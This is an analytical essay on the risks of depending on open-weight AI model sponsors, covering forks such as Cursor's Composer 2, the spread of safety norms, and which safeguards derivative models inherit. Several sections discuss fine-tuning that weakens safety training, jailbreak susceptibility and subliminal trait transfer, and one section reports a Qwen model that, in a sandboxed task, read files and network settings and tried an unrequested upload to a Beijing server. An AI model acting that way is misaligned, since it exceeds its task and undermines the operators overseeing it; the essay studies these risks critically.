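The third premise, that small contributions build up, holds least well for AI models. One of Valkey's contributors can repair a single function, and others can read the change, test it and add it to everyone else's. A training run changes a large part of the model's weights at once. If one volunteer teaches a copy more chemistry and another teaches a second copy Swahili, nobody can just add the two changes together to get a model that is good at both. Averaging the weights sometimes works, but the result can also be worse than either copy. A fork of a large model therefore needs one organisation that can pay for whole training runs.

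The same difficulty prevents the maker of a derivative model from transferring improvements from the sponsor's next model into its own. The maker has to start again from the new model and repeat its training. Valkey, by contrast, can adapt a fix from Redis as long as the code involved is still similar.

In *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, Gee (2026) responds to this kind of objection by arguing that training costs matter less across the whole group of open developers. Five Chinese labs and Mistral each run their own experiments under different constraints and publish the results, so good ideas spread among them. DeepSeek, for example, had to find more efficient methods because it couldn't buy the best chips. This is a fair account of how methods spread. As long as the labs keep publishing, users have a good chance of finding another sponsor to move to, but that doesn't help them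 continue developing the model they already have.

The fourth premise mostly fails for open-weight models. Redis lost twelve regular contributors when it changed its licence, but a model's sponsor has no outside contributors to its weights, so it can lose only customers and goodwill to a fork. Even those customers are more likely to leave for a rival's new model than for a reworked version of the sponsor's old one.

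### How Cursor built on Kimi

The closest thing to a large, lasting fork of an open-weight model comes from Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells an AI programming tool. Cursor depended on models from its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model it described as "frontier-level", without naming any base model.

Within a day, outsiders worked out that Cursor's Composer 2 was derived from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot employees publicly suggested that Cursor had no permission to use the model, then deleted their posts. The K2.5 licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot then issued an official statement congratulating Cursor and saying that it used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison,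 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

Cursor did much more than ordinary fine-tuning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by its research team, describes the work:

1. Cursor compared base models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they ran, and chose K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters.
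2. It continued the model's pretraining on a large set of data that was mostly code. This added knowledge, whereas a short round of fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour.
3. It added new layers, trained from scratch, that let the model produce text faster.
4. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted realistic programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's own product and learned from a score for each attempt.

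The results, as Cursor measured them, were as follows:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The comparison on CursorBench is the most flattering to Composer 2. Cursor drew the benchmark's tasks from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 in the same environment, which is reasonable for a model that will only run there. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 using its own testing setup, so most of Composer 2's apparent gain on that test may come from the difference in setup. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 is still about 11 points ahead of Moonshot's own figure for K2.5.

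Cursor seems to have used far more compute than Moonshot used to train the base model, Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor employee Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi. Other accounts of his remark refer to a quarter of all the compute, which would mean that Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, released on 18 May, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, or nearly six times the compute used for the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning needs little compute, but developing a model as far as Cursor did can require more than training the original.

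Cursor could therefore presumably have afforded the computing to train its own base model. Starting from Moonshot's weights meant it didn't have to assemble general training data, choose a design and get a very large training run to work from a random start. The weights also gave its model broad knowledge of language that a mostly-code dataset doesn't teach. In Cursor's own experiments, the better a model predicted code before reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterwards, so a weaker base would probably have led to a weaker product. Cursor ran those experiments on a small Qwen model, so it also relied on a release from a second sponsor, Alibaba. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the makers of Kimi and PyTorch, among others.

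Composer 2.5 is the best evidence that Cursor could go on without Moonshot for a while. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that it started from the same K2.5 weights and followed the same recipe as the previous version, so Cursor could improve its product without a new release from Moonshot. But two versions in two months don't show how long that can last. Staying on K2.5 fixes the size and most of the design of Cursor's model, and Moonshot has since released K3, which is almost three times as large and has a stricter licence. To build on K3, Cursor would have to accept those terms and repeat its training.

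Other users of Kimi gain little from Cursor's work. Cursor has published its methods and some of the low-level code it uses for training, but it offers the Composer models only in its own product. Anyone who wants to improve on Composer 2 has to start from K2.5 and repeat that work, whereas anyone can build on the latest version of Valkey.

### The forks that work for models

How well a fork of a model works depends mostly on how far its makers want to take it:

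| What they do | What they need besides the weights | Who can manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an old model available | Storage, servers and a licence that allows sharing | Any hosting company |
| Convert, compress or fine-tune it | Some computing power and suitable examples | Small firms and many individuals |
| Continue its training on a large scale | A big cluster, a lot of data and a research team | A few well-funded companies |
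| Train its successor | All of that, plus a new base model | A new sponsor |

A firm that sorts invoices needs only the first or second kind, so the right to fork does protect such firms. Cursor managed the third kind because it had a successful product to fund the training and a supply of realistic tasks to train on. Most users who lost their sponsor would have neither. The fourth kind is hardly a fork, since the new sponsor would decide on future releases just as the old one did.

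Fully open models ease these limits somewhat. If Ai2 stopped developing OLMo, another group could rerun the training from the published data and code, change what it didn't like and continue development. It would still need staff and computing power, which public training programmes might help provide.

The software around the models is easier to maintain without a sponsor than the models themselves, since people can improve it a few lines at a time. Companies that sell access to open-weight models have the same reason to maintain programs such as vLLM that Spacelift had to maintain a fork of Terraform. If a sponsor left, its users could probably rely on someone to keep its last model running, even if nobody trained a new one.

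## How a sponsor's safety norms spread, and when they do not

Keeping an old model running preserves what its sponsor trained into it, but the sponsor's habits may be harder to preserve. A safety norm is a practice that developers expect of every release, such as describing the training data or testing for dangerous abilities. People have made more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If all of those developers copied Alibaba's good habits, one company could improve much of the field, but its bad habits could spread just as widely.

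A practice can spread from a sponsor in four ways:

- people who build on a model copy its documentation or keep its default settings;
- the licence obliges them to pass on its terms;
- a hub or a large customer demands the practice from everyone;
- rival sponsors imitate it.

The causes of a common safety practice are easy to confuse. If every model on Hugging Face came with a section on risks, other developers might have copied Meta, Hugging Face's software might have inserted the section, or a law might have required it.

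### Documentation shrinks from one model to the next

Most documentation on Hugging Face is in the model card, a page where the uploader can describe a model's uses, limits and risks. A good card is easy to copy. The card for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* has a safety section that covers harmful requests, privacy, irreversible actions by AI agents, and three severe risks (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control). At least one repackager's page includes the same section.

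It would be good evidence of this kind of copying if derivatives included a risk section more often when the original has one, and if later derivatives changed after the sponsor changed its card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has the closest measurements. It collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones were made from which.

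About two-thirds of the models had a card. When both a model and its derivative had one, the derivative's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half the length. About 30% of derivatives had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated".

A shorter card isn't always worse, since it may refer readers to the original. Laufer and colleagues measured length and did not check whether the cards kept the original warnings. But the automatically generated text is a good clue to who sets the defaults. It appears in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) but not in those of compressed or merged models, so it probably comes from fine-tuning software. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, can generate a card whose section on intended uses and limitations reads "More information needed" until someone fills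 it in.

Another of their results fits this explanation. The descriptions of models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's. If each developer copied the parent's description and changed it at random, the opposite should be true. Something the developers share, such as a tool, seems to push their changes in the same direction.

Defaults therefore spread, but the company that writes the tools may have more influence over them than the sponsor. If Hugging Face added a question about risk tests to its automatic model card, far more developers would see it than would read Alibaba's documentation closely, though many would presumably leave the answer blank.

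### Licences lose their conditions

A licence can turn a sponsor's preference into an obligation. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a Gemma model or a derivative to include the agreement. This works only if the makers of derivatives keep the terms and users follow them. Researchers can check whether derivatives keep the terms on Hugging Face, where uploaders label their models with a licence. Checking whether users follow them would require evidence from real use, such as cases in which somebody stopped a forbidden use after a complaint.

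Unsloth kept Meta's licence on its copy of Muse Spark Open, but many uploaders are less careful. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. The changes are mostly to more permissive licences. When a derivative of a Gemma model has a different licence, the new one is most often Apache or MIT, which forbid no particular uses. Some models whose licence bans commercial use have derivatives under MIT, which allows people to sell copies.

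The other 85% are less reassuring than they look. Permissive licences, mainly Apache and MIT, make up more than 60% of the licences that uploaders report, so many derivatives had no restrictions to lose. A better measure would include only derivatives whose parents have restrictive licences.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal trouble. Carelessness could also explain much of it, because someone who picks Apache from a menu may never have read the Gemma terms. Either way, the next user sees a label that appears to permit everything.

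Models are often downloaded without a documented licence. Longpre and colleagues recorded the licences of the 2,875 popular models in their detailed sample, and those with no documented licence had 17.3% of downloads up to 2022, 29.5% in 2023 and 31.2% in 2025. Licences that allow open use covered 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025, so the data don't support the researchers' description of these licences as in steep decline, at least for recent years. Licences that require attribution rose from 0.2% of downloads up to 2022 to 3% in 2025.

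### Hubs and customers demand little

Hugging Face could refuse to host models that lack a licence, a model card or a risk assessment. The clearest sign of its influence would be a jump in compliance among new uploads after a rule took effect on a known date. In the figures above, a third of models have no card, which suggests that the hub has mostly left such matters to uploaders.

Hugging Face lets developers gate a model, so that users have to accept conditions and sometimes share information about themselves before downloading it. Meta has done this with Llama. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025, and that a third of those downloads also required users to share information. The sponsor decides whether to use a gate, and users can easily get around it if someone who has passed through it uploads an ungated copy.

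Large customers have more leverage because they can refuse to buy. If sponsors started publishing something soon after big buyers required it in their contracts, that would be evidence of the buyers' influence. Surveys give only a hint of what buyers want. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, and 17% named poor documentation. But developers who had given up on open models did not name compliance noticeably more often than those who still used them, so these worries don't seem to drive many customers away. A bank that asks about privacy mainly wants to protect its own data, and it can do that without checking whether the model helps people make weapons.

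Peer review at a scientific journal is a better example of a requirement that worked. DeepSeek published a technical report on R1 two days after releasing the model in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with what Meinhardt and colleagues describe as a 12-page safety report. According to *Nature*'s own news coverage, DeepSeek had added details about safety and training data in response to the reviewers' comments. DeepSeek wanted the paper published and the reviewers could withhold their approval, so they obtained information that no hub had required.

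### Why fewer models come with their data

The best measured change in any norm is the decline in disclosure of training data. Longpre and colleagues give these shares of downloads:

| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

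The rows don't add up to 100%, presumably because the status of some models was unclear. The paper's text gives the last figure in the top row as 39% and once describes it as the share of models that disclose *any* information about their data. That share would include the second row and come to nearly 43%.

These figures could mean that developers became more secretive, or that users moved to kinds of models whose developers had always been secretive. Up to 2022, 76.8% of downloads were for text encoders, models such as Google's BERT that turn text into numbers for search and classification. Google disclosed that it trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. By 2025, encoders made up 32.8% of downloads.

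If all encoder developers disclosed their data and no other developers did, the shift in downloads away from encoders would have reduced disclosure by 44 percentage points, even if no developer changed its disclosure practices. Disclosure actually fell by 39.5 points, so the shift in downloads could in principle explain the entire fall.

Between 2023 and 2025, disclosure fell by 18.7 points while the encoders' share fell by 10.6, so the encoders' decline can't explain the whole drop. Some of the difference may come from other changes in what people download, such as the decline of image encoders. The rest would have to come from developers disclosing less.

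It is hard to show that other sponsors are imitating Meta when they withhold training data, because each has its own reasons to do so. Publishing the data helps rivals and may invite lawsuits from copyright holders. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the incentive to restrict access grows as models become larger and more valuable.

### Rivals copy what wins users

Imitation is easier to recognise when a practice is specific and voluntary, and when rivals adopt it soon after one sponsor succeeds with it. Ideally, the rivals also say why they adopted it. Permissive licensing comes closest to meeting these criteria.

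Meinhardt and colleagues describe how quickly license terms changed in China. In 2024, Alibaba restricted the use of some Qwen 2.5 models, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache license, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license. The success of these models put pressure on other companies to release theirs openly. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 models that June. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, also under the Apache license.

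Meta followed a year later, releasing Muse Glimmer under an Apache license. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) welcomed the license as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Mark Zuckerberg was clearly thinking about competition with China. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs".

The practice that spread most visibly among sponsors was dropping the rules against misuse, which is hard to call a success for safety. It hasn't reached most of the largest new models, which Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot now release on stricter terms.

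### What sponsors publish about risk

Before releasing a model, a sponsor can set risk thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, invite outsiders to repeat the tests and publish the results in a system card or model card.

Only Meta's row in the table below describes a 2026 release. The other six companies' 2026 documents were not checked, so their rows describe 2025 releases and may understate what those companies do now. "Not checked" does not mean that a company did nothing.

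| Sponsor and release | Tests | Thresholds and outside testing | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | The most severe risks in its framework | Model met the thresholds, according to Meta; announcement names no outside tester | Model card at release, full report promised |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Biological and cyber capabilities, including in a copy trained for misuse | Model stayed below "High", according to OpenAI; outside experts reviewed the method | Model card at release |
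| Google, Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | Not checked | Technical report at release |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Safety report of 12 pages | Not checked | Technical report after 2 days, safety report after 8 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Section on safety evaluations | Not checked | Technical report after 2½ weeks |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (April 2025) | Performance benchmarks; safety tests not checked | Not checked | Technical report after 2 weeks |
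| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | Performance benchmarks; safety tests not checked | Not checked | Technical report after 1½ weeks |

Most of the information on the four Chinese companies comes from Meinhardt and colleagues. All four published their technical reports after releasing the weights. For a closed model, a delay of two weeks may not matter much, because the company can still add protections or withdraw access if readers find a serious problem. With open weights, thousands of people may have copies by then.

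Meta released Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was ready. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says that extra safety training produced strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured.

Meta's reports on its closed models show why the full report matters. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for the model's "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That judgement doesn't automatically apply to a copy on someone else's computer. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) found that, before Meta added protections, the next version reached the "high risk" threshold in at least one of the two domains other than loss of control. Meta released it because several layers of protection brought the risk down to "moderate or lower".

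Muse Spark Open is based on the next version, 1.2, and runs without any layer that exists only on Meta's servers. Meta may well have tested it thoroughly without those layers, but its announcement doesn't explain how the model passed.

OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and checked whether the copy crossed the company's threshold for dangerous capabilities. This test is specific enough that if Meta or Alibaba adopted it, that would be good evidence that they were imitating OpenAI.

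Irregular, an outside security company, tested the first Muse Spark. Its paper, *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reports that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level hacking challenges at least once but could not complete a full attack from start to finish. Irregular agreed with Meta that the model could not on its own carry out the cyberattacks described in Meta's framework. These results apply only to that model, and Meta's open release came two versions later.

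The practice has spread at least within Meta. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that uses several agents at once, and it assesses the same three severe risks as the card for the small Muse Glimmer. Meta's teams therefore applied one approach to closed and open models of very different sizes. A company can order its staff to do this, but it can't order the people who build on its models to do the same.

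### Did the norms change with the leader?

If the leading sponsor sets the norm, developers' habits should have changed between late 2024 and the spring of 2025, when Qwen replaced Llama as the model family that most people build on.

The shift from Meta to Alibaba as a leading sponsor probably doesn't explain much of the fall in training data disclosure. Neither company released the data behind its main language models, so replacing one with the other couldn't have made much difference. About two-thirds of the fall had already happened before 2025.

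Licences did become more permissive around that time. But Alibaba and DeepSeek took the lead just as competition intensified, and their rivals may have been responding to that rather than following a leader. It would help to know whether rivals also follow when the leader tightens its terms. Alibaba did so with the large Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but Moonshot had already done so with Kimi K3 in July, so Alibaba can't have started that trend.

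Risk reporting doesn't fit the claim either. Meta was still following its own framework long after it had lost its lead. It published its detailed reports on the Muse models in 2026, when far more people were building on Qwen than on Meta's models.

The law may explain some of these practices better. Constantin reports that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they are frontier models. A sponsor that offers an open-source frontier model in the EU therefore faces those duties whether or not it leads the market.

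Timing could help distinguish these causes. A law should change the behaviour of every company it covers at about the same date. Imitation should start with one sponsor and spread unevenly, including to countries without the law. If customers cause a change, it should appear first in models that companies sell to businesses. The table above has only one release per company, so it is not enough to apply these tests to risk reports. Doing so would require a record of what each sponsor published with every release over several years.

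### The safety practices of Chinese sponsors

Most new derivatives of language models start from Chinese base models, so it matters whether Chinese sponsors have safety norms worth copying. There is a reasonable case that they do. DeepSeek's safety report and Moonshot's safety evaluations are both public. In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds.

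Chinese sponsors must also follow their own government's rules. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that content restrictions and requirements such as model registration influence a model's development from data cleaning to fine-tuning. These rules serve political control as well as safety, and users abroad get the resulting restrictions along with the weights. A government's norms can thus spread through a sponsor's models, although various investigations found the censorship fairly easy to remove.

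In tests cited by Meinhardt and colleagues, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) than comparable American models. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, but independent researchers also found DeepSeek's protections easy to bypass. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a sponsor can adopt the habit of publishing safety reports well before its models become hard to misuse.

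## Which safeguards and flaws derivative models inherit

A safety report describes a model as its sponsor released it. Many people run a version that somebody else has since compressed or fine-tuned, and the report may be wrong about that version. Derivative models inherit the base model's flaws and some of its safeguards (technical measures against harmful behaviour or misuse) through the weights, though later training can weaken those safeguards. Other safeguards run on the sponsor's servers and don't carry over.

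| Where the safeguard sits | How it works | Does it come with the weights? | Does it survive ordinary fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The sponsor removes dangerous material, so the model never learns it | Yes | Mostly, unless the new data puts the knowledge back |
| Safety training | The sponsor teaches the finished model to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Often only in part |
| Filter model | A second model checks prompts and answers | No, but some sponsors offer one as a separate download | Yes, if someone runs it |
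| Hosting service | The company running the model watches for misuse and closes accounts | No | Yes, but only for that company's customers |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the first kind of safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that could help someone make biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then checked those documents with a small classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

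The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered one and did as well on unrelated subjects. To test how easily the knowledge would return, the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning should restore even less of the knowledge, because training data for a task like sorting invoices has no reason to include texts about pathogens.

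The experiment is less reassuring about a determined and wealthy user. Its 300 million training tokens are about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and Cursor's work on Kimi shows that a company can train someone else's base model for much longer. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompts, for example from a search tool.

Filtering training data works best when dangerous knowledge is easy to separate from useful knowledge. Hacking is harder to filter than biological weapons, because people who repair software need to know how attackers break into it. Filtering by topic also can't remove bad habits such as flattering users, which a model can learn from text about anything. Still, filtering is the safeguard that derivatives inherit most reliably. OpenAI filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, so every model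 built on it starts with the same gap in knowledge.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Safety training leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Developers can damage this without meaning to.

The best-known experiment is from the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5.

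Almost every example in a dataset like Alpaca shows the model doing what the user asked. Fine-tuning on this data probably strengthened the model's tendency to comply, and the data contained no examples of when to refuse.

Both models are old, and the effect may be smaller in newer ones. It is also hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning could noticeably change a model's safety score. A developer who retrains a derivative with even slightly different settings should therefore test it again.

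Prominent models can also become less safe when another company trains them further. DeepSeek made its distilled version of Llama by training Meta's model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues found the distilled model less safe than Meta's original. DeepSeek wanted a model that reasoned better, and presumably didn't intend to weaken Meta's safeguards.

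Compressing a model changes it less than fine-tuning does, so a compressed copy should keep most of the original's safety training. Heavy compression can still change how a model answers borderline requests, so anyone who repackages a compressed model for others has good reason to check those answers.

### Filters and hosting services stay behind

Several sponsors offer filter models for download, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A filter reads the user's prompt, the main model's answer or both, and flags anything that breaks its rules. The filter is a separate program, so a developer can fine-tune the main model without damaging it, and one filter can protect many derivatives.

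A filter model works only if someone chooses to run it. A company that offers a chatbot to schoolchildren has good reason to use one, while a person who wants help with a cyberattack will leave it out. Filter models therefore mostly protect the customers of responsible developers and do little to protect the public from people who misuse a model on their own computers.

A hosting service can notice patterns across messages, such as one account sending hundreds of versions of the same suspicious request. When a company runs Qwen on a cloud owned by one of Alibaba's rivals, Alibaba can't see these patterns, and the rival decides how closely to monitor use. No outsider monitors use when the company runs Qwen on its own machines.

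### What Meta and Alibaba pass on

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make up for the protections that stay on Meta's servers. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta still advises developers to add guardrails suited to their own product.

Derivatives of Muse Spark Open inherit the extra training, but fine-tuning can weaken this kind of safeguard. Meta's promised evaluation report would be much more useful to people who build on the model if it included tests of fine-tuned copies as well as the original.

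Alibaba's new measures for Qwen4-Max look more durable in one respect. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills and kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If Alibaba had released the weights, derivatives would have started from a model trained without the attack data.

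Only people who use Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's services get these protections, because its weights are closed. Developers who want a very large open Qwen model still have to start from Qwen3.8-Max, which predates the announcement. Alibaba may have used some of the same cleaned data for Qwen4-35B-A3B, the small open model it released in December, but Stan's account covers only Qwen4-Max. Anyone fine-tuning the small model would need to test whether it has the same safeguards.

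### One flaw can reach many products

Suppose three companies each sell an AI assistant that fails on 1% of requests. If the failures are independent, all three assistants will fail on the same request about once in a million requests. If the failures all come from a flaw inherited from the same base model, all three will fail together once in a hundred requests. Using one assistant to check another's work would then give a customer much less protection than it seems to.

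Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

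Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar mistakes, as one would expect if derivatives inherit flaws. But the most accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies, so part of the overlap must have other causes, such as similar training data or questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. The tests measured knowledge, so they don't show how often related models fail on the same harmful requests.

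One experiment suggests that models from the same base can pass on traits in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers, which contained no mention of owls. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models.

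Loving owls is harmless, but the researchers got a similar result with a model they had trained to misbehave. Developers often use one model to write training data for another. If both are derivatives of Qwen, bad behavior could pass from the first to the second even when a person reading the data finds nothing wrong.

Flaws can also spread through code, since a coding model's mistakes end up in other people's programs. Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, cites an analysis of four Chinese coding models by the consultancy Booz Allen. Three of them wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a government. Booz Allen noted that there was no proof of intent, and Owen gives no figures for the difference.

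### A Qwen model tries to send a file to Beijing

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which reports a possible flaw of this kind in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba had released that model two months earlier as a preview of the Qwen4 design. Cohere was testing it on a set of security analyst tasks in a sandbox with no internet connection.

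Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, describes the task. The model had to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script and runs it. What it did instead was this:

1. In its reasoning, it wrote that it would not use any tools.
2. It listed the temporary files on the machine and checked which programs for transferring files were available.
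3. It read the machine's network settings.
4. It tried to upload a short test text to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing.

The sandbox blocked the upload. The text did not include the file list or the network settings, so a successful upload would not have leaked them. When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. It calculated that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). This upper limit assumes that the service's work resembles Cohere's tests. A model that mostly answers questions about holidays would have far fewer occasions to transfer files.

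To look for a cause, Cohere's researchers gave the model the beginning of its own earlier command hundreds of times and had it write the rest. In 23 to 36% of cases, it tried to contact an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Constantin reports that when the researchers then added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

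The first increase is expected, since a command that saves a download needs an address. The second is more interesting because an Alibaba address led the list. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, notes that the 64 addresses the model produced also included Amazon and Microsoft addresses and placeholders. None of these follow-up tests measures how often the model would contact such addresses without being led towards them.

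Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Several developers wrote on X that they found it unremarkable. Some thought the model was testing whether its rule would detect a harmless transfer. Franzen notes that the rule concerned downloads while the model attempted an upload, which weakens this explanation.

An accident of training seems the most likely cause. If Alibaba trained the model in test environments that stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to repeat those commands. According to Owen, the security company Zenity Labs also thinks the cause was harmless. Franzen checked the storage address after the report came out and found that it didn't exist. That would be odd for a working spy channel, although the address may have existed during the test.

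Cohere also published only one complete record of the behaviour, and Cornelißen notes that it ends before the result of the upload. Nobody has run the same test on Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek, so the behaviour may not be specific to Qwen. Cohere sells competing models to governments and used the report to argue that governments should set rules on where models come from.

Cornelißen reports that Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Alibaba does not appear to have published an explanation or a corrected version of the model since then. Stan connects the safety measures in Qwen4-Max to the criticism of earlier Qwen models, but Alibaba has not presented them as a fix. The measures would not help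 people running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

The case matters for dependence even if the cause was innocent. By late October, people had downloaded the model more than 3 million times from its official page, where Qwen offers it under a community licence. Others had made compressed copies and coding versions. These may well show the same behaviour, but no one has published tests of them. A fine-tuned version could show it more often, less often or never.

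### Why a released model is hard to repair

If Alibaba decided to correct the model, it would have to do much more than a software company that releases a security update:

| Step | Software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | The same input usually causes it again | It may appear once in 100,000 calls |
| Find the cause | Engineers trace it to particular lines of code | The sponsor looks for a likely source in the training data, which outsiders rarely have |
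| Correct it | Engineers change those lines | The sponsor trains the model further, which also changes other behaviour |
| Test the correction | Run the existing tests and a new one for this fault | Repeat the safety and performance tests, with enough runs to catch a rare fault |
| Release it | Publish a small patch or a new version | Publish new weights, often hundreds of gigabytes |
| Update derivatives | Copy the changed lines from the original project | Repeat the fine-tuning and compression on the new weights |
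| Reach users | Many programs update themselves | Each user has to replace the model |

Testing is a bigger obstacle than it may look. If a fault occurs with probability p in each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1 in 100,000 calls, a developer who makes 1,000 test calls has only a 1% chance of noticing it. To be 95% sure that a correction has brought the rate below that level, the sponsor would need about 300,000 calls without a failure. The calls would also have to resemble the situations that cause the fault.

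Updating derivatives takes the longest, because every developer has to do it separately. Suppose one company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen for programming, a second compresses the result to fit on a laptop, and a third builds that version into a product. After Alibaba releases corrected weights, the second company can't start until the first has finished, and the third has to wait for both. If the first company has closed or lost interest, the correction doesn't reach the other two. With ordinary software, the third company could often apply the fix directly to its own copy.

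A sponsor could shorten this by publishing the correction as an adapter, which people who run the original model could install quickly. The adapter might not work on a model that someone has since fine-tuned heavily, because it would be made for the original weights.

Users can also protect themselves without waiting for anyone to fix the model. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload, and a company can do the same by blocking its AI agents from contacting any address their task doesn't require, which takes an administrator perhaps an afternoon. This works well for a fault like this one, where the harmful action has to pass through a network connection, but it can't stop a model from giving a patient bad advice.

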